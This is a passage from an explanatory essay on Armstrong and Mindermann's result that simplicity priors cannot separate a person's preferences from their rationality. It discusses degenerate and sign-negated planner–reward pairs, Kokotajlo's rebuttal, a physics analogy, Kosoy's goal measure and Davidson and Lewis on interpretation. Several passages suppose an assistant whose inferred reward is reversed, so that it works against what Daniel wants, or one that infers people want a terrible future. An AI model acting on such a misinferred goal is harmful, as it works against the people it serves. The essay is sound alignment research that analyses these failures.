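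The complexities of a pair and its double negation differ by at most c bits (Proposition 8). The fourth map turns (p, R) into (−p, −R), so the negated pair is at most c bits more complex than the original. Applying the map again cancels the minus signs and restores the original, so the original is also at most c bits more complex than the negated pair.

Neither proof uses any facts about people, and Proposition 7 holds whatever the simplest compatible pair is. If it were the intended pair, choosing the simplest pair would give the right answer, and the degenerate pairs would be at most c bits more complex. The propositions prove only that the degenerate pairs are nearly as simple as any compatible pair. Occam's razor fails in the way Armstrong and Mindermann expect only if the intended pair is also noticeably more complex than the degenerate ones. They argue that it is, but leave this as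 a conjecture.

### What a few bits are worth

A small difference in length can have a large effect on probability. If the intended pair were, say, 20 bits longer than a rival, its weight would be 2^(−20) of the rival's, so it would start at odds of about one to a million.

In science, evidence can easily overcome odds like these. If a theory that starts 20 bits behind correctly predicts 20 results, each of which its rival gives a 50% chance, the two become equally probable, and further successes put it ahead. But compatible planner–reward pairs all predict the same behaviour, so the odds stay at one to a million however long the observer watches. A simplicity prior is normally a starting point for learning from data, but here it alone determines which pair the observer favours.

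The effect of a negated pair depends on which of the two is shorter. An assistant that is unsure of Daniel's reward function and wants to maximise his expected reward can average the candidate reward functions, weighted by their probabilities, and act on the result. Suppose that only account A and its double negation, account C, are in play, and that C is 3 bits longer. C then has an eighth of A's weight, which is one ninth of the total, and the average is:

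(8/9) R + (1/9)(−R) = (7/9) R

This is account A's reward function on a smaller scale, so the assistant acts as it would if it were certain of account A. Other lengths give a different result.

| Length of negated pair | Its share of the weight | Averaged reward |
|---|---|---|
| 3 bits longer | 1/9 | (7/9) R |
| The same | 1/2 | 0 |
| 3 bits shorter | 8/9 | −(7/9) R |

In the bottom row, the sign is reversed, and the assistant tries to stop Daniel exercising on his rested evenings. Proposition 8 permits all three rows as long as c is at least 3, because it limits the size of the difference but not its direction.

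Degenerate pairs make matters worse if they are much shorter than the intended pair. The indifferent pair has a reward function of zero, so it contributes nothing to the average. The greedy pair contributes R_π and the anti-greedy pair −R_π. Suppose the greedy pair is 1 bit shorter than the anti-greedy pair and 20 bits shorter than account A. On a tired evening, the greedy pair favours television by 1 point. The anti-greedy pair favours exercise by 1 point but has half the weight, so television stays ahead by half the greedy pair's weight. Account A favours exercise by 0.5 points, but has only about a millionth of the greedy pair's weight. The assistant therefore lets Daniel watch television, as if it had concluded that whatever he does is what he wants. Account A could decide the outcome only if the greedy and anti-greedy pairs cancelled almost exactly.

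### How large is c?

The lengths above were invented, but we can estimate c for a real language. Suppose a person's policy is already defined in Python as a function `pi`, and the possible actions as a list `A`. The reward function R_π is `lambda s,a:pi(s)==a`, which is 19 characters long. The greedy planner is `lambda R:lambda s:max(A,key=lambda a:R(s,a))`, which is 44. At eight bits per character, the two together take 504 bits.

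The prior depends on the difference between two description lengths, not on their ratio, so 504 bits matters even though it is tiny compared with a description of everything a person would do in every possible situation. If c is about 500, Proposition 7 allows the simplest compatible pair to be about 2^504 times more probable than the greedy pair, a number with 152 digits. A pair can therefore be nearly as simple as another and still be far less probable. A more compact language would shrink the gap, but even 20 bits would be enough for Occam's razor to reject the degenerate pairs if the intended pair were the shorter one. The outcome depends on whether the intended pair needs more extra bits than the degenerate pairs do.

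The Python example also shows that preferring the simplest explanation may do little to determine the sign of a reward. If we replace `max` with `min` in the planner and `==` with `!=` in the reward function, we get a person who always picks the action with the lowest score, and whose reward function gives 0 to everything they do and 1 to everything else. This is the anti-greedy pair with 1 added to every score, which doesn't change the person's choices. It is 63 characters long, the same as the greedy pair.

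The NeurIPS reviewer who saw little novelty in the regret bound also objected that the constant C in Armstrong and Mindermann's submitted version might be large, because it had to satisfy several conditions at once. Under one theorem, the three degenerate pairs were among the simplest in a big enough set of compatible pairs. But the number of pairs that could be as simple or simpler grew exponentially with C, so a large C would make the theorem weak.

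By another theorem, the intended pair was more complex than the degenerate ones if describing a person's policy together with their errors took over 5C bits more than describing the policy alone. The reviewer thought that this assumption needed a justification, and that the 5 looked chosen to make the proof work. It was chosen for that purpose, because the degenerate pairs could be up to 4C bits longer than the policy, and extracting the policy and errors from the intended pair could take another C bits. After reading the reply, the reviewer found this explanation convincing and raised the paper's score.

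The published propositions are tidier because they compare the degenerate pairs directly with the simplest compatible pair and no longer count how many pairs might be simpler. They still hold for any value of c, which depends on the language, so they are a strong result only if c is small. The reviewer's request for an upper bound was therefore fair, and the Python estimate suggests a bound of hundreds of bits for an ordinary language, rather than millions.

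### Choosing the language

Simplicity also depends on the language, and no bound on c can remove this dependence. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a language in which the single character "0" stands for the intended pair and every other pair has an extremely long description, so applying Occam's razor would give the intended pair. This language is c-reasonable only for an enormous c, because the maps turn a one-character description into a very long one.

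A less extreme language could be c-reasonable for a small c and still have the same short name for the intended pair. Ordinary instructions for running and wrapping programs would keep the degenerate pairs within c bits of the intended pair, which would still be the simplest. But to design this language, someone would already have to know the intended pair, which is what the observer is trying to find.

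Theorists usually play down the choice of language by citing the *invariance theorem*, which *The Okinawa Lectures on Entropy* (2026) restates. For any two universal languages U and V, meaning languages that can express every possible program, an object's complexity in U differs from its complexity in V by at most a constant C(U, V), which is the same for every object. This is because a program written in V will run in U if we put an interpreter for V in front of it, and the interpreter's length doesn't depend on the program.

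The constant can be as large as we like if we choose the languages badly. *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* holds that the constant has a reasonable size for reasonable languages, which leaves open what makes a language reasonable. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) suggests calling a language natural if it has no extreme built-in biases, such as a short name for a long and arbitrary number. One possible test is whether the language has a short interpreter in another language that everyone accepts.

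Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, reply that this test only moves the problem to the choice of the agreed language. They also describe Markus Müller's attempt to avoid that choice. He judged languages by how easily they simulate one another and looked for a set of weights on them that this process would leave unchanged, but no such weights exist.

The choice of language matters less for prediction as data accumulate. Leike and Hutter note that when a predictor uses a simplicity prior to forecast a sequence that some program generates, changing the language changes the total number of mistakes only by a constant, so a bad language causes some extra mistakes early on but not indefinitely.

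They show that decisions are different, using AIXI, a theoretical agent that has a simplicity prior over all computable environments and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. For any computable policy, they construct a language whose prior makes it very likely that any departure from that policy leads to zero reward for ever. The agent then follows the policy for as long as it expects more than some small amount ε from doing so. If ε is 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, this language needs at most 10 extra bits to run any program written in the original one. Those ten bits are enough to keep the agent on the policy because it never tries anything else and so never collects the evidence that would correct its prior.

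The observer of Ruth is in an even worse position than AIXI, which could at least escape by experimenting. If two languages rank the intended pair and a rival in opposite orders, nothing Ruth does will show the observer which ranking to trust.

### Counting running time as well as length

Kolmogorov complexity ignores how long a program takes to run, which might give the degenerate pairs an unfair advantage. To find the best action under R_π, the greedy planner has to score every available action, and it runs the whole policy for each score. With a thousand actions, it runs the policy a thousand times to find an action that a single run would have given. A human brain has limited time and energy, so we might expect a better account of a person to be a fast program as well as a short one.

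In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann consider two measures that include running time. In both, l is the length of the programs for the planner and the reward function together, and t is the number of steps needed to run one on the other:

Kt = l + log t

KT = l + t

The observer looks for the programs that minimise the total. With base-2 logarithms, a weight of 2^(−Kt) equals 2^(−l)/t, so doubling the running time halves the weight. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *speed prior* follows a related principle, which *The New AI* describes as favouring the fastest way of describing an object instead of the shortest. Under that prior, the total probability of everything that takes longer than t steps to compute is at most inversely proportional to t.

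Neither Kt nor KT penalises the indifferent pair. The indifferent planner does not use its reward function, so it takes about as long to run as the policy itself. The argument behind Proposition 7 therefore still applies. If the intended pair generated Ruth's behaviour quickly, the indifferent planner could run the same program internally and be almost as fast.

The greedy pair does run more slowly, but the penalty under Kt is small because running the policy a thousand times adds only about 10 to the logarithm. Under KT, which counts every step, the penalty could be very large. Armstrong and Mindermann remove it by letting the planner read the source code of the reward function instead of only receiving its scores. They write R_π as a recognisable wrapper around the program for the policy. The modified greedy planner checks for the wrapper, and if it finds one, it runs the program inside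 once and returns the result. Otherwise it compares scores as usual. It makes the same choices as the ordinary greedy planner but takes little longer than the policy. The same method works for the anti-greedy pair.

Armstrong and Mindermann only sketch this proof, and for the two greedy pairs it depends on changing what a planner can receive as input. Someone who insists that planners may receive only scores can reasonably reject that part. The proof for the indifferent pair needs no such change, and one degenerate pair with a short description and a fast program is enough to show that a speed prior would not remove them all.

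Practical machine learning rarely uses any of these measures. Engineers usually apply *regularisation*, which penalises complicated models in a way a computer can calculate, for example by discouraging large parameters. In an introduction to the republished version of Armstrong's essay, Rohin Shah, editor of the series on value learning, points out that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and does not clearly extend to every form of regularisation. Shah still takes it as a sign that regularisation would also fall short. A designer could choose a penalty that excludes the degenerate pairs, but would need a reason to think it favours the right account among those that remain.

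### Dividing complexity between wants and rationality

Of the degenerate pairs, the indifferent one puts all of a person's behaviour into the planner and leaves the reward function empty, while the greedy and anti-greedy ones put it all into the reward function and use a trivial planner. Limiting the complexity of only one part does not exclude all three, because a limit on the reward function still allows the indifferent pair and a limit on the planner still allows the other two.

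Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three. Armstrong and Mindermann answer that an observer can easily build a balanced pair that is just as useless, by using a simple rule to divide the states into two groups and a different degenerate pair for each group. For Ruth, the rule could be whether she is at home or at the office. At home, her planner returns "bicycle" whatever her reward function is. At the office, it picks the action with the highest score, and her reward function gives 1 to the bus. On this account, she has no wants in the morning, and in the evening she wants to do exactly what she does. For a real person, the rule might depend on whether the minute is odd or even. A different rule could divide the complexity between the planner and the reward function in any other proportion.

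Splitting a policy this way may make its description longer. A person relies on much of the same knowledge and habits in odd minutes as in even ones. If the observer measures the planner and the reward function separately, both descriptions must include this shared material. Measuring them together avoids the repetition, because one program can produce both. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that their construction may not be the simplest balanced pair, but see no reason to expect a sensible pair to be simpler. They add that most such proposals they have heard are motivated by a wish to escape the theorem rather than a principled view of planners and rewards. That motive would not matter if the requirement worked, but it is hard to see why describing what someone wants should take as many bits as describing how they pursue it.

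A reader of Armstrong's essay proposed a more substantial requirement. The reward function should be simple, and the planner should be quick to run and good at getting reward, or at least much better than acting at random. This excludes all three degenerate pairs. No planner can do better than random when the reward is always zero, the anti-greedy planner does as badly as possible, and R_π is about as complicated as the policy itself. But the reader soon noticed that the rule tends to select simple goals that are useful for almost any purpose. An observer applying it to someone who works hard to earn money might conclude that the person wants only money.

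One reply to this proposal was that people's actions might, for reasons nobody yet understands, be making a terrible future more likely than random actions would. An AI system that assumed people are good at getting what they want might then infer that they want that future. Armstrong added that rejecting any particular reward function is easy, taking at most one bit of information, but that a great many others would remain, many of them simpler than the right one. Requiring people to be effective may still be sensible, but it is an assumption about the planner that neither a person's behaviour nor a preference for short programs can supply.

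## Is the explanation people would accept really the more complicated one?

Armstrong and Mindermann's case against Occam's razor depends on Conjecture 9 in their paper. They conjecture that, for a human policy and a reasonable language, the complexity of the intended pair exceeds the minimum among compatible pairs by more than c bits. They leave the conjecture informal because an exact definition of a reasonable pair would probably solve the observer's problem by itself.

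### The evidence for Conjecture 9

An acceptable account of a person must describe their errors in great detail. Armstrong and Mindermann use the example of anchoring, in which an irrelevant number influences a later judgement. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. The intended pair must include the size of this effect for each person and each product, not just the general fact that anchoring happens, and so account for why anchoring seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People judge one another's mistakes so easily that they may not notice how much information this takes. Social skills also feel simple but are very hard to program.

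However, much of this detail is already in the policy, since π records what Ruth would pay for chocolate after seeing any number. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore also need to show that the intended pair contains information the policy lacks. They argue that it does, because people disagree about what counts as rational. They cite a 1984 study in which Joan Miller found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Miller attributed this to different cultural ideas of what a person is.

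People within one culture also disagree about what is rational. In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky studied the Allais paradox, which involves two choices between lotteries. In a standard version, the first choice is between $1 million for certain and a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The second choice is between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million. Many people choose the certain million first and then the 10% chance of $5 million. Nobody who maximises expected utility would do this, because the second choice is the first with an 89% chance of $1 million removed from both options. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, Slovic and Tversky's participants disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one of them.

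So a description of Ruth's errors depends partly on who describes them. Asking Ruth herself wouldn't solve this, because her answer would vary with how and when someone asked.

The remaining evidence is that nobody has found a simple rule for turning a policy into an acceptable account of a person, although philosophers and economists have long worked on the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this as an indication, not proof.

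### Kokotajlo's reply

In 2019 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on the risks of advanced AI, objected that none of this evidence shows that the intended pair is longer than its rivals. He proposed the opposite hypothesis, that the intended pair is the shortest way to generate the policy, and called it the *Occam sufficiency hypothesis*. He did not believe it, but he thought Armstrong and Mindermann had given little reason to reject it.

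The hypothesis is consistent with Proposition 7, which implies only that the degenerate pairs are at most c bits longer than the simplest pair. The indifferent planner must contain a program for π. Suppose the shortest such program works out Ruth's wants and her planner, then runs the planner on the wants. Then the indifferent pair is the intended pair plus a few lines that discard everything except the resulting behaviour, so an observer who checks programs from shortest to longest will find the intended pair first.

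Kokotajlo accepted that the intended pair is very complex, but a human brain produces π, so every account of π is very complex, and only the comparison between accounts matters. He also accepted that the intended pair contains more information than the policy. But so does every way of generating the policy, including the shortest, because the policy alone doesn't determine which way is the true one. He compared the long search for a rule to physicists' search for the laws of nature, which is also unfinished, though few people conclude from this that Occam's razor is no use to physicists.

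He is right that the evidence doesn't refute his hypothesis, but the disagreement between cultures does limit it. If Americans and Indians would accept different accounts of Ruth, at most one can be the shortest, so "the account people would accept" may not refer to a single pair.

Kokotajlo also gave an example in which simplicity does seem to guide our judgement of motives. A man says he cares about the poor, but he gives little, gives it conspicuously and gives it to ineffective charities. One explanation is that he does care and has a separate excuse for each of these facts. A much simpler one, which most of us would prefer, is that he wants his friends and himself to believe that he cares. But both explanations describe a man who wants something recognisable and pursues it fairly sensibly. The example therefore shows us using simplicity to choose between explanations we already find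 reasonable, while Conjecture 9 concerns all compatible pairs.

Kokotajlo doubted the hypothesis for different reasons from Armstrong and Mindermann's. He expected a mature science of the brain to describe behaviour using many components, none of them labelled "planner" or "reward". People would then have to argue about which components an assistant should serve and which it should try to improve on, and the length of the program would not settle the argument. He also worried that some very short programs could be bizarre. A universe with simple laws might produce beings who simulate ours and write down someone's policy in enormous burning letters. "Run that universe until the letters appear, then read them" could then be a very short program for the policy. Because it would take extremely long to run, Kokotajlo thought a speed prior might be more suitable than length alone.

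### Does the list of errors cost extra?

Armstrong replied that a short program can use the intended pair, but not the policy alone, to calculate what he called the bias function, which gives the size of Ruth's mistake in every state. The intended pair must therefore be at least about as complex as the policy and the bias function together. The degenerate pairs also have bias functions, but these give the same number in every state and so add almost no complexity.

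He compared the pairs to two compressed image files. Both open into the same picture, but one also contains a small blank image and the other a large, complicated one. If both files are as small as possible, and the complicated image is at least partly independent of the picture, the file that contains it must be larger.

Kokotajlo answered that this begs the question. If the intended pair is the shortest way to generate the policy, the two images would not be independent, because anyone who has the shortest program for π already has the pair and can calculate the bias function from it with almost no extra code.

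Suppose the picture shows a furnished room, and the smallest file that can produce it contains a three-dimensional model of the room and a camera position. A view from the opposite corner may look nothing like the original picture, but adding it to the file takes only a second camera position. If the smallest file were an ordinary compressed photograph instead, the second view might take as much space as the first. Armstrong assumes that Ruth's policy is like the photograph, while Kokotajlo hypothesizes that it is like the model of the room.

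A standard identity in the theory of Kolmogorov complexity shows what they disagree about:

K(p, R) ≈ K(π) + K(p, R | π\*)

Here (p, R) is the intended pair and π\* is the shortest program for the policy. The last term is the number of bits needed to get from that program to the pair. The two sides differ by at most a constant that depends on the language but not on the person. Since the simplest compatible pair is about as complex as the policy, the last term is also roughly how many more bits the intended pair takes than the simplest one. Kokotajlo's hypothesis is true or nearly true if this term is close to zero, and Conjecture 9 is true if it is large. Nobody has calculated or estimated it for a person.

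Armstrong conceded that there might be a simple way to get the bias function from the policy, but he took the failure to find one as evidence that none exists. This evidence is weak, because a rule can be short to state but impossible to carry out. One such rule is "Find the shortest program that generates this policy, and report its planner and its reward function." If Kokotajlo's hypothesis is true, and the program has parts that we can recognise as a planner and a reward function, following this rule gives the intended pair. No philosopher or economist could have tried it, because it requires a complete human policy and a practically unlimited amount of computing.

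Shah, the editor of the series on value learning, sided with Armstrong for another reason. There are many ways to split a policy, and if N of them are about as complex as the right one, the chance that the right one is the simplest is about 1/N. Kokotajlo replied that the rivals are not a random sample. Any theory has countless variants that add a small, pointless detail, but each variant is longer than the original, so a search that starts with the shortest theories finds the original first. Otherwise, Occam's razor would fail everywhere.

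### Rivals of equal length

Kokotajlo's answer works for rivals that consist of the right account with something added. It doesn't work for accounts A and B of Daniel's evenings, because neither is built from the other. In account A, tiredness makes Daniel undervalue exercise, and in account B it makes exercise worth less to him. Suppose Python already has the list of actions `A`, a function `v(a)` for what an activity is worth to Daniel when he is rested, and a function `d(s,a)` for how much appeal it loses in state `s`. The loss is 0.6 for exercise when he is tired and 0 otherwise.

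| Account | Planner | Reward function | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: tiredness misleads him | `lambda R:lambda s:max(A,key=lambda a:R(s,a)-d(s,a))` | `lambda s,a:v(a)` | 51 + 15 = 66 |
| B: he is fully rational | `lambda R:lambda s:max(A,key=lambda a:R(s,a))` | `lambda s,a:v(a)-d(s,a)` | 44 + 22 = 66 |

The only difference is that the seven characters `-d(s,a)` belong to the planner in account A and to the reward function in account B. Character counts are only a rough guide to Kolmogorov complexity, and another language might make one account a few bits shorter. But that would be no reason to prefer that account, because the difference would come from how the language handles brackets and names rather than from anything about Daniel.

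This tie would remain even if an observer had excluded all the degenerate pairs. Simplicity would still not show whether Daniel would be better off at the gym on a tired evening. Armstrong made a similar point in the exchange. He wrote that two bits of information are enough to rule out the three degenerate pairs, but that an observer who went on to exclude every other bad pair would by then have defined the right one by hand.

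### The comparison with physics

Kokotajlo's broadest objection was that Armstrong and Mindermann's argument proves too much, because it would also imply that physicists can't discover the laws of nature. Physicists explain the history of the universe, E, as the result of applying dynamical laws, L, to initial conditions, C, so that L(C) = E. The equation has the same form as p(R) = π, and it also has degenerate solutions.

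| | Preferences | Physics |
|---|---|---|
| What the observer knows | The policy π | The history E |
| How it is split | Planner p and reward function R | Laws L and initial conditions C |
| Everything in the first part | Indifferent planner, zero reward | Laws that list every event, empty initial conditions |
| Everything in the second part | Greedy planner, R_π | Laws that do nothing, initial conditions that contain all of history |

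These degenerate pairs need be only slightly longer than the simplest pair, because they can use the simplest pair to generate E. The true laws and initial conditions are complicated and contain information that the history lacks, and physicists are still looking for them. Kokotajlo argued that, by Armstrong and Mindermann's reasoning, Occam's razor should therefore lead physicists to a degenerate theory. He allowed that this conclusion might be true, but predicted that the argument would not impress most philosophers of science, even those who agreed with the conclusion.

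Armstrong replied that physicists are trying to predict what happens, which corresponds to finding π. Splitting π into what a person wants and how rational they are is a further step. Physicists could finish their work with unlimited data and perfect reasoning, but the observer of Ruth starts with unlimited data and still has to choose how to split π.

Shah made the same distinction between predicting behaviour, which Occam's razor can help with, and splitting it into a planner and a reward. Armstrong returns to this distinction in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, where he writes that he attributes preferences to people to find out what to satisfy, not to predict them better.

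Kokotajlo objected that physicists need the split. They want to know what would have happened if things had been different, for example whether anyone would have launched nuclear missiles if the launch codes had appeared on the internet. To find out, they change the conditions and apply the same laws. If the laws are a list of actual events, changing the conditions doesn't change the predicted events, so the theory implies that publishing the codes would have been harmless.

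Shah agreed that Occam's razor alone might fail at this task in physics too. If it succeeds there, he thought, it is because the universe really runs on simple laws that stay the same whatever state it starts in. He would be astonished if people really had a reward function in their heads that they were trying to maximise and that drove their behaviour.

Another participant pointed out that the laws of physics apply at every moment, so the history of the universe contains countless examples of what they do with different inputs. Ruth's planner receives only her reward function, and the observer sees only the resulting policy. To learn about her planner the way physicists learn about laws, the observer would need to see what the same planner does with other people's wants.

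Kokotajlo's example of the launch codes also has no equivalent in Ruth's case. Her policy specifies what she would do in every situation she could be in, including those that never happen. The disagreement about what she wants remains even though the observer knows all of this.

Armstrong develops this difference in *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*. He imagines a theory in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. Any observation that counted against this theory would also count against Einstein's, and the main reason to prefer Einstein's is that it is simpler. But an engineer who believed in the angels would get the same results, so choosing the wrong theory makes no practical difference. A commenter noted, however, that someone who cares about angels might act differently after coming to believe in them.

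Observation can't separate accounts of a person that predict the same behaviour, but those accounts can recommend opposite actions. Another commenter on the essay described someone who drinks a lot of coffee. Perhaps this person would prefer to drink less but can't wake up without it, in which case an assistant should help them cut down. The same person has never tried heroin. If they tried it, they would be happy and would behave like someone who wants more, so perhaps they want heroin now and are making a mistake by not taking it. With a suitable model of error, each account fits everything the person does.

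The physics analogy therefore supports Kokotajlo only in showing that the truth can still be the simplest explanation when a degenerate rival is nearly as simple. But it offers little reassurance about preferences, because being wrong about which of two equivalent theories is true usually does little harm in physics. Armstrong also states in the essay that the simplest explanation of human behaviour is that people are always fully rational. Kokotajlo's hypothesis contradicts this, and the essay gives no new argument against that hypothesis.

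### Wanting the opposite

Under Proposition 8, a pair and its double negation have nearly the same complexity, which would remain a difficulty even if Kokotajlo were right about the degenerate pairs. His hypothesis is plausible to the extent that Ruth's behaviour really comes from something like a planner working on something like a reward function. But the negated pair contains the same planner and reward function with both signs changed, so whatever makes the intended pair short makes the negated pair short too.

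Kokotajlo again replied that the negated version is the original with something added. He argued that if Occam's razor couldn't separate the two, it also couldn't separate any other theory from a version with two inversions that cancel out. Armstrong answered that Occam's razor works elsewhere, so its failure here shows that preferences are a special case.

Account A and its double negation, account C, differ very little in simplicity. In Python, account C's planner is `lambda R:lambda s:min(A,key=lambda a:R(s,a)+d(s,a))` and its reward function is `lambda s,a:-v(a)`. Together they take 67 characters, one more than account A. At eight bits per character, account C gets 1/256 of account A's weight, which seems right. But the extra character is a minus sign, needed only because we stored Daniel's tastes as a list of how much he likes each activity. If the list gave how much he dislikes each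 one, account C would take 66 characters and account A 67.

Physicists face the same choice, but they don't need to know which sign is right. They call the electron's charge negative by convention. Reversing the sign of every charge and of every electric and magnetic field would give an equally simple theory with the same predictions. For Daniel, however, the sign determines whether an assistant gives him what he wants or what he most wants to avoid. An observer needs a reason other than program length to believe that people mostly pursue what they want.

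### Measuring how well behaviour serves a goal

Some researchers have tried to supply such a reason by defining what it is to pursue a goal. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on a mathematical theory of intelligent agents, writes in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) that she argues the opposite of Armstrong and Mindermann's conclusion. She proposes to infer a goal from a policy by measuring how hard it would be to achieve the goal as well as the policy does. A simplified form of her measure is:

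g₀(π) = max_U [ min_π′ K(π′) − K(U) ]

U is a utility function, which scores an entire course of events and serves as the reward function. For each U, we find the simplest policy π′ that is expected to do at least as well as the agent's policy π, using a simplicity prior over the environments the agent might be in. We then subtract the complexity of U from the complexity of π′. The utility functions with the highest results are the best candidates for the agent's goal. A high result means that the goal is simple to state but matching the agent's success takes a complicated policy.

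Take a chess program whose shortest description is a million bits long, with the other lengths invented for illustration.

| Possible goal | Simplest policy that does as well | Complexity of the goal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winning | 300,000 | 1,000 | 299,000 |
| Making exactly the moves it makes | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Nothing | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Losing | 100 | 1,000 | −900 |

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* explains the second row. A goal of following the policy is about as complex as the policy, so citing that goal doesn't simplify the explanation. The same formula excludes the zero reward because every policy serves it equally well. It excludes the goal of losing because a program that always plays the first legal move will lose at least as often as one that tries to win.

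This measure solves the problem of the sign by making an assumption about the planner. It assumes that an agent is trying to maximise U, though they may fall short, and leaves out the possibility that an agent reliably achieves the opposite of what they want. That assumption is reasonable for people, and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem only implies that it has to come from somewhere other than the policy.

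Related proposals make comparable assumptions. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) adapts a method from IRL to measure how far a system's behaviour is directed at a given utility function or at one of a given class. It also describes 2018 work by Laurent Orseau and colleagues, who infer goals using a simplicity prior over utility functions and a fixed model of error. Because the model of error is fixed, the simplicity prior is needed only to choose the goal. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) defines an agent as something that responds in the best way for some utility function, and notes that anything then counts as an agent with a constant utility function. Describing a system this way produces no false predictions but also no informative ones.

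None of this helps us choose between accounts A and B. Under account B, Daniel's utility function includes an exception for tired evenings, which makes it slightly longer. But the simplest policy that does as well as Daniel must then include the same exception, which makes the policy longer by about the same amount, so the two changes roughly cancel in Kosoy's formula.

*Finding Goals in the World Model* is more optimistic about cases like this. It proposes weighing the simplicity of a person's goals against how intelligently the person pursues them, and predicts that a lower intelligence score will explain irrational behaviour better than odd exceptions in the goals will. It doesn't specify the weighting, but suggests that researchers could probably find the best one by seeing what works. To judge what works, though, they would need to recognise a correct account of what someone wants, which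 is the judgement the method is supposed to replace.

Kosoy gives another reason to think that error and preference can be separated. People recognise many of their irrational habits as irrational, and often behave differently once they learn about them. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* she takes this as a sign that such habits come from limited computation, limited information or noise, and are not a fundamental part of what people want. This may well be true of mistakes in arithmetic, but it is less convincing for the Allais paradox, where Slovic and Tversky's participants disagreed about which answer was the mistake.

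Kosoy's proposal is also unfinished. She conjectured that if a policy is ideal for two different utility functions, the two must be equivalent in a certain limited sense, so that a perfect agent's behaviour would more or less reveal its goal. According to a later note in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, the conjecture is false as stated, though other versions might be true. She expects near-perfect inference to be possible only for agents that are already close to ideal, and an assistant can't improve on what those agents do. With less capable agents, errors in the inferred goal might cancel out the benefit of pursuing it more effectively. She suggests giving the assistant an advantage such as faster computing, but has no proof that this would be enough for people.

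John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis offers another route to a simple split. It holds that many kinds of learner will arrive at the same high-level concepts, such as "tree", because of how the world is organised. If "what this person wants" is such a concept, a good model of Ruth might contain it even if nobody put it there, and the choice of programming language would matter less. An observer would still have to find the concept inside the model and check that it matched what people mean by wants. The disagreements Miller found give some reason to doubt that people all mean the same thing.

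## How do philosophers think beliefs and desires can be read from behaviour?

Philosophers asked how behaviour could reveal what someone wants long before anyone tried to program a machine to work it out. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge a debt to David Hume, but their theorem has at least as much in common with a later debate about how we interpret other people.

### Hume's gap between is and ought

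In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume complained that writers on morals move from claims about what is to claims about what ought to be without explaining the step. Armstrong and Mindermann call their theorem an instance of this gap, treating a person's behaviour as the "is" and the reward function as the "ought".

As it stands, the comparison fails. "Ruth wants a seat on the evening bus" describes Ruth's psychology, and it doesn't follow that anyone ought to find her a seat. A thief's desire for other people's jewellery is also a psychological fact. The theorem therefore describes a gap between two kinds of fact, those about behaviour and those about wants, much as a doctor may be unable to tell from a cough which of two infections caused it.

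Descriptive facts could also close the theorem's gap, whereas on Hume's view no amount of description implies what anyone ought to do. If we somehow learned that tiredness lowers Daniel's estimate of exercise by 0.6 but doesn't change what exercise is worth to him, account A would follow from that fact and his behaviour.

To save the comparison, Armstrong and Mindermann would need to show that nobody can learn such a thing by description alone. One argument for this is that we seem to need a view about how Daniel should have judged in order to say that tiredness distorts his judgement and doesn't just change his tastes. The American philosophers Donald Davidson and David Lewis went further, arguing that we can't attribute beliefs or desires to anyone without using standards of this kind.

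### Belief and meaning

Davidson's problem, which he called *radical interpretation*, is how to interpret a speaker of a completely unknown language when we know only which sentences the speaker accepts as true, and when. In an example adapted from Lewis's *Radical Interpretation* (1974), a man called Karl says "Ionlay!" whenever a lion appears. The word might mean that a lion is present, and Karl believes that one is, or it might mean that a teapot is present, and Karl mistakes lions for teapots. Any meaning fits what Karl says when paired with suitable beliefs, just as any reward function fits Ruth's policy when paired with a suitable planner.

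Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas, in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*, describe the resulting circle, in which the interpreter needs Karl's beliefs to work out his meanings and his meanings to work out his beliefs. Davidson looked for "a method for holding one factor steady while the other is studied", and found it in the *principle of charity*. The interpreter assumes that Karl is mostly right about what is in front of him, so "Ionlay!" probably means a lion. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy article *Donald Davidson* divides the principle into coherence and correspondence, roughly the assumptions that a speaker's beliefs mostly agree with one another and with the world. Davidson thought that interpreters must make these assumptions. If someone seemed to be wrong about nearly everything, we would have more reason to doubt our translation than to conclude that they were so mistaken.

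### Lewis's six constraints

Lewis extended the problem from Karl's language to Karl as a whole: "Given P, the facts about Karl as a physical system, solve for the rest." The rest is what Karl believes, what he desires and what his sentences mean. P covers every particle in his body, his whole history and what he would do in other circumstances, so it includes his policy and his brain. Lewis was asking how the physical facts make it true that Karl wants one thing and not another, rather than how anyone could find out what he wants.

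Lewis answered with six principles that any correct interpretation must more or less satisfy. The excluded interpretations in this table are illustrations and do not come from Lewis.

| Principle | What it requires | An interpretation it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Charity | Karl believes and desires roughly what we would in his place | He has seen many lions and teapots but can't tell them apart |
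| Rationalization | His beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does | He runs from the lion although he wants it to eat him |
| Truthfulness | He and the people he talks to try to speak truly, and expect this of one another | "Ionlay!" means that there is no lion, and everyone always lies |
| Generativity | Finite and fairly simple rules give the meanings of his sentences | "Ionlay!" means a lion on weekdays and a teapot at weekends |
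| Manifestation | His beliefs normally show in what he is disposed to say | He privately disbelieves everything he says, for no reason |
| Triangle | His beliefs are the same in his language and in ours | He accepts "Ionlay!", which means that a lion is present, but doesn't believe that a lion is present |

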